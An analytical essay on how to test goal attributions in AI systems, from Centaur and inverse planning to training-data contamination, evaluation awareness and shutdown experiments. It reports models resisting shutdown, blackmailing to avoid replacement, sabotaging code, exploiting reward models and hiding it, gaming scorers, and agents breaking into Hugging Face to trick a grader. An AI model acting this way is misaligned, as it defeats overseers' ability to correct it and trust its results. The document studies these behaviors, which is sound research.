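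The experiment doesn't support the claim that a goal-based model predicts better even with the wrong planner. Swamy and colleagues measured the robot's reward, and a robot can earn a high reward because of a false prediction. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than it did, so the robot merged. Merging turned out to be the better choice in the long run, but the robot's own short-range planning would have missed that. Swamy and colleagues expect that, in general, a network with enough of the right data will outperform a goal-based model whose assumptions are wrong.

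They also took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The goal-based model again tended to do better. But several of the altered drivers were slower, which made it easier for the robot to merge in front of them.

### Centaur

The networks in these experiments were small and had narrow training data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger direct model on broader data. They took the large language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, reads a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, and predicts the participant's next choice.

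Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training data, and it predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models did. Those participants had taken part in the same experiments as people in the training data, so this result shows little about new situations. But Centaur also predicted people's choices when the experimenters put a new story around a familiar task, when they changed the structure of a task, and when they used a kind of task missing from Psych-101. A new story may leave the best choice unchanged, so changing the structure or using a new kind of task is a more demanding test.

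Nobody gave Centaur a list of goals or a planner, so it counts as a direct model in the sense used so far. But it may still have learned to use goals in its predictions. Experimenters usually tell participants what to aim for, such as earning as many points as possible, and Centaur's input includes those instructions. Llama had also been trained on a great deal of text in which people explain one another's actions by what they want.

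*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns. Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success at reproducing behavior as a sign that it works somewhat like a human mind. Reproducing behavior is weak evidence for that, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices. But a direct model that predicts well can be a serious rival to a goal attribution even if it doesn't resemble a mind.

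### Having a language model write the goal-based model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of inverse planning is that someone has to describe the environment, the possible goals and the planner by hand, which gets harder as situations become more realistic. A language model can do some of that work. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a language model turns a description of a situation into a formal model of the agent and its surroundings, and an inverse-planning program then infers what the agent wants or believes. For example, if a note says that an elevator is broken, the language model can remove the elevator from the map before the program plans any routes.

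A hybrid like this still depends on the language model's list of goals. If the true goal isn't on the list, its starting probability is zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it. An observer should also finalize the list before the test, as she would if she had written it herself.

### What a goal attribution has to beat

A goal-based model predicts better when the observer has little data on the new situation but knows what has changed, and when the agent plans roughly as she assumes. Economic models that transferred better than machine-learning algorithms to new groups of people and gambles had a similar advantage. A direct model does better when its data cover situations like the new one, especially if people plan badly in consistent ways. A network with enough records could learn that some new drivers stop suddenly when a car comes up behind them. An observer who assumes that drivers plan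 well won't expect this unless she includes panic in her model of their planning.

How much a successful prediction supports a goal attribution therefore depends on which direct model she compares with the goal-based one. Suppose the mouse in the rearranged grid goes right, to which inverse planning gave a probability of 0.79. If the direct model is a habit of turning left, which gave a right turn a probability of only 0.12, the result favors the goal-based model by about 6.6 to 1. But if the direct model is a network trained on thousands of other mice in grids with moved food and new walls, and it gave a right turn a probability of 0.85, the result slightly favors the network. The turn still favors cheese over seeds as the mouse's goal by 7.4 to 1, but it no longer suggests that predicting the mouse's behavior requires attributing a goal to it.

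If the goal-based model predicts slightly less accurately than that network, the mouse may still have a goal. The network may have learned that mice head for cheese, in which case both models predict well for the same reason. The observer could test both models on a change that is missing from the network's data. For example, if the mouse has learned to use levers elsewhere, she could put the cheese behind a door that opens only when the mouse presses a lever. If the network's predictions become much worse while the goal-based model's stay accurate, she has evidence for the goal that she couldn't have obtained by showing only that her model predicts better than one based on the left-turning habit.

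## Whether a test situation is new to a model trained on the web

An observer who has the records a network learned from can check whether any mouse in them used a lever. She can rarely make a similar check for a large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text in a collection too large for anyone to read. That collection may contain her test, word for word or in paraphrase. It may also contain stories, papers and forum posts about AI systems in exactly the situation she wants to create. Shah put his example of reversed tic-tac-toe online in 2018, so a language model that plays the reversed game well may have been trained on a description of what a player who wants to win should do.

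So far, a situation has counted as new if the observer didn't use its outcome to form her attribution. With a language model, she also has to consider the text the system was trained on. The hypothesis that the system repeats its training text is a direct behavior model, and it predicts well wherever that text covers the situation.

A researcher needs to know whether the training data included the exact test item, such as its wording and answer, and whether they included similar situations, such as an AI learning that its owners will replace it. She also needs to know whether the model treats the situation as a test. These answers can differ. For example, a scenario written yesterday can't be in the data, but many older stories with the same plot may be.

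### Looking for the item

Anyone can search a model's training data if its developers publish it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models. It compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion documents and finds the longest passages that appear in both, usually within a few seconds. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. An observer could look up the wording of a test in the same way.

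The tool only finds exact matches, though. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke longer passages into fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first. The search could also miss a paraphrased test. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. And many companies keep their training data secret.

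*Membership inference* means using a model's outputs to infer whether it trained on a given text. The methods usually rely on models' tendency to fit their training texts unusually well, for example by giving them a higher probability than similar texts. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such methods on models whose training data they knew. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing, partly because these models train on a huge amount of text and go through it only a few times.

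The line between texts inside and outside the training data is also blurred. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text outside the data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a paraphrase may carry the same information as a training text without matching it. So even with a perfect method for detecting exact wording, the observer would not know whether the model had read the substance of her test.

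One can also try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) did this with a widely used set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in public software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for 15 turns per task to draw out details of the task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording. In one case, Gemini gave the description and the fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Reciting a test is good evidence that a model was trained on it, but failing to recite it is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model may learn from a text without being able to quote it.

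The audit also shows that memory can easily be mistaken for skill. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning contained information memorized from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required. Someone who saw only the passing result would have credited the model with working out the fix.

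### Making a situation the model can't have read

A more reliable approach is to write new items that resemble an old test and keep them private. A model that does much worse on the new items may have memorized the old ones, but the new items may also be harder or have faulty answers. When OpenAI stopped using its old set of programming tasks, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

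Another approach is to use events or tests that are newer than the model's training data. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a test in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this behavior in models whose initial training on text ended before the test was published, so they could not have read about it during that training.

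This only rules out that the model saw the item itself in training. Developers can still add similar situations in later training, and Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios much like the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios, so the low rate was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures from scenarios beyond the blackmail test, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model is less likely to have memorized new scenarios like these, but their plots may still be familiar.

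An observer can also change the rules of a familiar task but keep its form. In base nine, for instance, 27 + 62 is 100, but a model that repeats the answer from ordinary arithmetic will give 89. As with reversed tic-tac-toe, she must check separately that the model understands the new rule and can apply it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They trained models on documents describing the language, then on examples that used four of its rules. As this second stage went on, the models followed those four rules more often. They followed four other rules, which they had only read about, less often, so reading about a rule was evidently not enough to make the models apply it.

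### The familiar story as a rival

Suppose a language model learns that its operators are going to shut it down, and it tries to stop them. A goal of survival predicts this. But for decades people have written about machines that resist being switched off, and a model trained to predict text has learned how those stories go. Its training data also include essays by AI researchers explaining why a machine with almost any goal would resist. So when the model resists, it could be continuing a familiar story.

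If resistance has a probability of 0.9 under the survival goal and 0.5 under a coin toss, observing it favors the survival goal over the coin toss by 1.8 to 1. If its probability under the familiar story is 0.8, observing it favors the survival goal over the story by only about 1.1 to 1. An observer who doesn't consider the story as a rival explanation will overestimate how much she has learned about the model's goal.

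The two hypotheses overlap, because a model that continues a story about a machine scheming to survive has to work out what such a machine would do. If the model has real tools, it may then act much as a model that wants to survive would. The hypotheses' predictions differ more clearly when the details of the story change. Changing the AI character's name, for instance, should have little effect on a system that simply wants to survive, but it may affect which story the model continues.

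Kutasov and colleagues found such an effect when they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treats this kind of prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AI characters before its safety training. The name didn't change what sabotage would achieve, so a single fixed goal doesn't easily explain the difference. But safety training could have tied good behavior to the name Claude, in which case the difference wouldn't show where the bad behavior came from.

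### Adding and removing stories about AI

Changing what models read tests the familiar-story explanation more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. For one model, they replaced the 9 percent of documents a filter had flagged for discussing AI or evil machines. For two others, they added artificial articles and stories, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly.

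They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The added documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, covered scenarios (%) | Bad choices, other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
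| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would produce the bad choice half the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 percent may mostly reflect guessing, but the drop to 9 percent clearly doesn't. The documents about bad behavior changed the model's choices only in scenarios they covered, whereas those about good behavior also changed its choices in other scenarios. After further training in conversation and safety, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still chose better than the one trained on ordinary text. Strangely, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did too.

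In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported adding these documents to the training of a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The documents had the expected effect on the same questions, though a smaller one. In more realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent, its average score did not differ significantly whether it had been trained on documents about good AIs, bad AIs or neither. This suggests that a story has less influence in situations that resemble it less, especially after a lot of training on reasoning. It doesn't show that stories in general have no influence in those situations, because all three versions had already been trained on web text about AI.

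In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut an agent's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. But stories about admirable AIs could reduce blackmail even if that text hadn't caused it. The model trained without most discussion of AI is more direct evidence about causes, but it was small and only answered questions.

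A document can also make an action more likely without showing anyone doing it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that only discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how people score its work. In their largest model, the rate of this behavior rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on documents saying that Claude often does this, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on documents saying that it never does. Later training weakened most of these effects. An observer who searches the data only for examples of the behavior could miss this influence.

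When several goals fit the same examples, the text a model was trained on earlier can determine which goal it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning (further training on examples) if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

Baines and colleagues tested how robust this effect is. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ignored cost. All 8,192 training examples fitted both motives. When the two motives later called for different crews, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and one that had read about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Someone who knew what each model had read could have predicted these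 results, but not from the examples alone.

They then replaced 2 percent of the examples with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46 percent of the time. Yet the first model still talked about the charter much as before and claimed to prefer rules to profit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between a model's stated beliefs and its behavior. Its model learned from documents that exploiting flaws in a task is compatible with good behavior. It expressed this belief even in debate, but it still became more generally misaligned when it learned to exploit such flaws. To predict a model's choices, an observer therefore needs to know which behaviors it was trained to perform, as well as which documents it was trained on.

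### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also recognize that it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what they do.

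Models don't always mention that they have recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5 percent. But Opus 4.5 brought this up unprompted 11.0 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 percent. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

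The same paper summarizes evidence that recognizing a test can change behavior. Adding or removing reasoning about being tested changes how often models take covert actions, and models that say they are in a test often behave more safely. But when researchers directly manipulated models' awareness of tests, the size and direction of the effect differed between models. OpenAI also notes that documents about AI behavior might reduce bad behavior in tests by making models better at recognizing when they are being tested.

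A goal attribution has to specify whether the model believes it is being tested. A model that wants to survive and thinks its testers are watching has a reason to behave well. If it thinks a shutdown is fictional, it has no reason to resist, but it may act out resistance because the scene seems to call for it. An observer should therefore vary the signs of a test separately from what is at stake. She could, for example, present the same choice once in realistic office records and once in an obviously artificial puzzle. If the model behaves differently, she shouldn't assume that its behavior in the puzzle shows what it would do in ordinary use.

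### New enough to separate the rivals

A situation should count as new enough to test a language model if the best direct model built from the training data doesn't already predict the outcome. This standard is more useful than complete novelty, which would rule out almost every test because hardly any situation is completely unlike everything on the web. It is close to Musgrave's sense of novelty, with the direct model as the rival theory. It makes novelty a matter of degree that depends on which direct model the observer uses.

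Suppose she changes the shutdown scenario so that complying keeps the model running and defying its operators gets it deleted. If the model is following the familiar story, it might still defy them with a probability of 0.7. If it has a survival goal and understands the new arrangement, that probability might be 0.1. Compliance would then favor the survival explanation over the story by 3 to 1. The scenario is still about a machine facing shutdown, but it now helps distinguish these two explanations. It doesn't distinguish a survival goal from obedience, because an obedient model would also comply.

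By this standard, whether the exact item was in the data matters less. If the data contain many versions of a scenario with conflicting endings, its outcome may still be open, whereas the outcome of a new scenario with a very predictable plot may not be.

A language model is itself a direct model built from its training data. If the observer used it as its own rival, it would predict its own behavior perfectly, and under this standard no situation would ever be new. She needs a separate model for the comparison, such as an earlier version from before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. She could ask that version to continue the scenario as a story. If the earlier version usually writes a scene of resistance, the later model's resistance is poor evidence of a survival goal.

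A similar model trained on the same text without stories and discussions of AI would be an even better comparison. If that model resisted shutdown just as often, those texts would be a less likely explanation. But this comparison takes a lot of computing. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on high-end chips to train each of their models, which were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

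## Testing rival goals in language-model agents

Researchers have disputed which goal explains language models' resistance to shutdown, and have changed the scenario to find out. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of math problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and kept answering. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable of the 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

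A survival goal predicts this behavior. But the prompt had told the models to solve the problems, and a model whose only goal is to finish them also has a reason to keep the machine on. Or the model may be trying to follow its instructions when two of them conflict and it is unclear which takes priority.

### Making the instructions clear

At Shah's suggestion, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They built a similar environment and ran the model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. In one, they told the model that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. In another, they kept the original instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers.

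| Supposed goal | Shutdown interrupts the task | Prompt says shutdown takes precedence | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running, whatever the instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Finish the task, whatever the other instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Follow the instructions | Unclear | Complies | Complies |
| *What Gemini 2.5 Pro did* | *Complied in 7% of runs* | *Complied in 100%* | *Complied in 100%* |

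The 7 percent compliance rate exaggerates the model's resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. Many of the failures were attempts to save work or submit answers early. When the prompt warned the model that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84 percent. The clearest prompt also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Correcting that mistake may therefore explain some of the final rise to 100 percent.

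The Google DeepMind researchers had improved the prompt after reading Gemini's reasoning, so its success with Gemini was partly accommodation. They then tried it on o3 and o4-mini, and neither model resisted shutdown in 500 runs. All three models still complied when the researchers added to the prompt that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, a participant repeated part of the experiment with Palisade's code. o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's.

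Palisade agrees that a drive to complete the task explains much of the resistance, and says it never attributed the behavior to a general wish to survive. It disputes that clear instructions always remove the resistance. Thorstad reports that in Palisade's experiments, an instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 percent with a clearer version of the instruction, and 2 percent when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

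Palisade also argues that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so it matters how many prompts each side tried. It says it found the shutdown resistance on about its second attempt. This is a fair point about how common such behavior might be, but it doesn't make the survival explanation more likely, because the models also complied when the shutdown came after the task, a condition that needed no special wording.

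The results count strongly against a survival goal that outweighs clear instructions, at least in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but they provide little evidence for or against a weaker one. Even the prompt that threatened to wipe the model clearly instructed it to comply, so a model that valued survival but valued obedience more would have behaved the same way. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible. A better test for such a preference would resemble the one with two equally short paths, in which Arghal and colleagues' model showed its weak attraction to a useless key. The prompt could tell the model that its work is finished and that the user doesn't mind whether the machine stays on.

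In a comment on the reply, one reader instead described the model as working out that staying on would help it finish the task, but not considering this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. The same reasoning could lead a model to seek money or access in situations that no instructions cover. Nanda answered that the experiment shows only a model protecting the task it was given, not a general tendency to preserve itself. Both descriptions predict the same behavior in all three conditions in the table. Their predictions could differ if developers trained a goal into a model and then gave it a prompt that mentioned neither the goal nor the shutdown.

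Gemini's beliefs about the test also make its goals harder to infer. Under the original instructions, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't comply at once. After the warning, it did so in 89 percent of such runs. A model that thinks it has to solve a puzzle may work around a shutdown without valuing either survival or the math problems.

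### A goal that researchers put there

Nobody knows for certain what Gemini was trying to do, so nobody can check which of the competing answers is right. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a case in which they chose the goal themselves. They taught a language model that *reward models*, which are programs that score a model's outputs during training, have 52 biases, all of them invented. One bias, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and then to hide that it was doing so.

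An observer who sees such a model put chocolate in a soup could say that it wants high scores from reward models, or that it has learned a few dozen unrelated habits. The second account is a direct behavior model, much like the tic-tac-toe player's table. Both accounts give the same predictions for every bias the model learned to exploit, but different ones for a bias it has only read about. A model that wants high scores should act on that bias too, while a list of habits gives no reason to expect this.

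Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some biases, then tested it on others that they had left out of the training. It exploited those too. This is good evidence against the explanation that the model had only learned a list of habits. It is also evidence that the training worked as intended, which the CoinRun agent showed they could not take for granted.

But reading alone could also have produced the behavior, as with Hu and colleagues' models. A model that has read many claims about AI systems and chocolate might add chocolate to recipes through association, without wanting a high score. An experimenter could test this by giving the model convincing evidence that reward models have started to penalize chocolate. A model that wants high scores should then leave the chocolate out, while one that only associates recipes with chocolate should keep adding it, or even add more.

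Looking at which words training has made more likely doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. *Diff Mining* compared a model's outputs before and after training and found that words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in another bias) and "AI" had become more likely. This would help an auditor who knew nothing about the training to guess at possible goals, but "chocolate" would become more likely under all three explanations.

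### Harmful actions for an assigned goal

Developers often state a model's goal in its prompt, but an observer may still not know how much the model will do to protect that goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) combines 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts in which the model could save its goal only by doing the harm. The paper tests one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is far smaller than today's leading models.

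One hypothesis is that the model weighs the importance of the goal against the severity of the harm. Another is that its safety training makes it refuse certain kinds of harm, such as deception, whatever is at stake. Or its choice may depend mostly on how the question is asked.

To test the weighing hypothesis, Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to commit. These questions never set a goal against a harm. From the answers, they gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. They then predicted the log-odds of choosing the harm in a conflict as

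log-odds = a + bG − cH

They fitted the constants a, b and c to some of the conflicts and predicted the rest. The formula explained 56 percent of the variation in the held-out conflicts, compared with 23 percent for importance alone and 30 percent for severity alone. It did almost as well (54 percent) when they held out every conflict involving a particular goal. Adding an adjustment for each category of harm raised the 56 percent only to 59, so refusing by category explains little beyond what the weighing hypothesis already explains.

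These predictions about new combinations support the weighing hypothesis for this way of asking. But when Jaipersaud and Creager instead estimated a separate effect for each goal and each harm from the conflicts themselves, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation. Something about the individual goals and harms therefore influenced the choices besides the model's ratings of their importance and severity.

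They then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional stories and changed how the model had to respond.

| What the model had to do | Harmful choices or actions (%) |
|---|---|
| Choose between two labeled options | 37.5 |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8 |
| Choose its next action from a list of software tools | 73.8 |
| Act in a simulated mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3 |
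| Same, but work out which action would save the goal | 25.4 |
| Same, but also find the facts in the messages | 2.8 |

The first three rows use the same stories, so the goal and the harm were the same in each. But the rate rose by 26 percentage points when the model had to call a tool rather than write a sentence. If the model had a fixed preference between the goal and avoiding the harm, and always acted on it, the rates should have been about equal. An attribution fitted to the sentences would have badly underestimated how often the model would act harmfully with tools.

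Predictions about which conflicts are riskiest were more reliable. The model was much less willing to choose the harm when a conflict was presented in a story than when it was stated in a short question, but the conflicts stayed in roughly the same order of risk (rank correlation 0.69). An observer could therefore use the short questions to decide which conflicts to examine first, but not to estimate how often the model would cause harm.

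The lowest rate in the table comes from the runs in which the model had to search the mailbox. Of those runs, 84 percent ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, and only about 13 percent ended in refusal. In most of them, the model may never have worked out that it faced a choice. The low rate therefore does not necessarily show that the model became more reluctant to do harm, and this change of situation may not have been diagnostic.

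In a separate experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3 percent of the time after an inserted refusal. They conclude that the model's one-word choice almost perfectly predicts its action in this setting. But the model followed the inserted answer even where it would rarely have given that answer itself, so it may have been staying consistent with what it appeared to have said. Asking for the choice and the action in separate conversations would show how much of the link between them depends on this consistency.

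### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, was asked to investigate why only after the attack. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program scoring their tasks worked so that they could trick it. The obvious rival explanation is that they wanted to steal solutions.

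The agents' circumstances make METR's reading plausible. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and many were already confident of this. They had also found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An agent with these beliefs would have more use for information about the scorer than for a solution.

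The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning. They used AI analysts to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
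| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the counts do little to distinguish METR's reading from its main rival. The analysts also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels closely. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

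The agents had little reason to disguise their motives in this reasoning, since they discussed cheating openly there and seemed to expect the scorer to look only at their actions. But the reason an agent writes down may not be why it acted. All 100 agents in the table had joined the attack, so the table can't show whether interest in the scorer made an agent more likely to join. If the few agents that stayed out were just as interested, that interest would not explain why some agents joined and others didn't.

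In a sealed simulation, an experimenter could tell the motives apart by changing what the agents believe they would find. In the predictions below, each agent has only one motive and joins if the attack would serve it.

| Main motive | Only information about the scorer is there | Only solutions are there | Both are there, but the agent works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how the scorer works | Joins | Stays out | Attacks |
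| Find solutions | Stays out | Joins | Attacks |
| Help other agents | Joins | Joins | Stays out |
| Gain access of any kind | Joins | Joins | Attacks |

Helping others should have its own row despite its low count, because some agents risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the other agents. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, so they may also have been following a trained habit of accepting requests from other agents. A test in which another agent asks for help with something useless to the group would help distinguish this habit from a wish to help.

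The agents might recognize the simulation as a test, and the experimenter may not have access to the model behind the original behavior. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query, and OpenAI says it has since deactivated the model. Experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol would show only what GPT-5.6 Sol tends to do.

The existing records allow a weaker test. Someone could read each agent's reasoning up to the moment it joined the attack, write down what they expect it to look for first once it has access, and then check what it did. One agent in the report, which coordinated much of the work on cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs its tasks used. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if that hope was its reason for taking part.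 But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

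## Whether utilities fitted to language models' choices predict new behavior

The experiments on shutdown, harmful actions and hacking each compared a few goals chosen in advance. Researchers can also have a model make thousands of choices and fit a utility to every outcome at once. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that value systems have emerged in the models and are more coherent in the larger ones.

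If a fitted utility attributes goals to a model, it should predict more than the choices it was fitted to. Later studies have tested this in situations that differ from those choices to varying degrees. The most similar tests use new pairs of the same outcomes. Others alter the outcomes, ask for a related decision, or check whether the model works harder when an outcome it prefers is at stake.

### From forced choices to utilities

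Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answers A counts as indifferent.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

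P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. As with a soft-optimal agent, choices become less predictable as the options get closer in value.

This restricts behavior, unlike the twitching robot's utility function, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the fit uses only 1,000 numbers to describe the choices between them. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 percent.

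Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives there. If two countries have the same a, and b is higher for one of them by 2.3a, then one life there is worth ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. How worrying this is depends on whether GPT-4o would act on such a ranking outside the questionnaire.

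### New pairs of the same outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of animals, saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, and political policies. They fitted a separate ranking for each model and kind of outcome, then tested it on pairs they had left out of the fitting. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices between these pairs, and the worst ranking predicted 88.9 percent.

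This accuracy shows that a single ranking summarizes a model's answers well, and that an observer can use it to predict the model's answers to comparisons she hasn't tested. The ranking can't be an artifact of overfitting, because an overfitted ranking would have failed on the held-out pairs. But each outcome in a held-out pair had already appeared in other pairs, so the test is closer to predicting the mouse's next trip through the same maze than its first trip through a new one. The Thurstonian model fits a separate number to each outcome, so it can't predict choices involving a new, 501st outcome.

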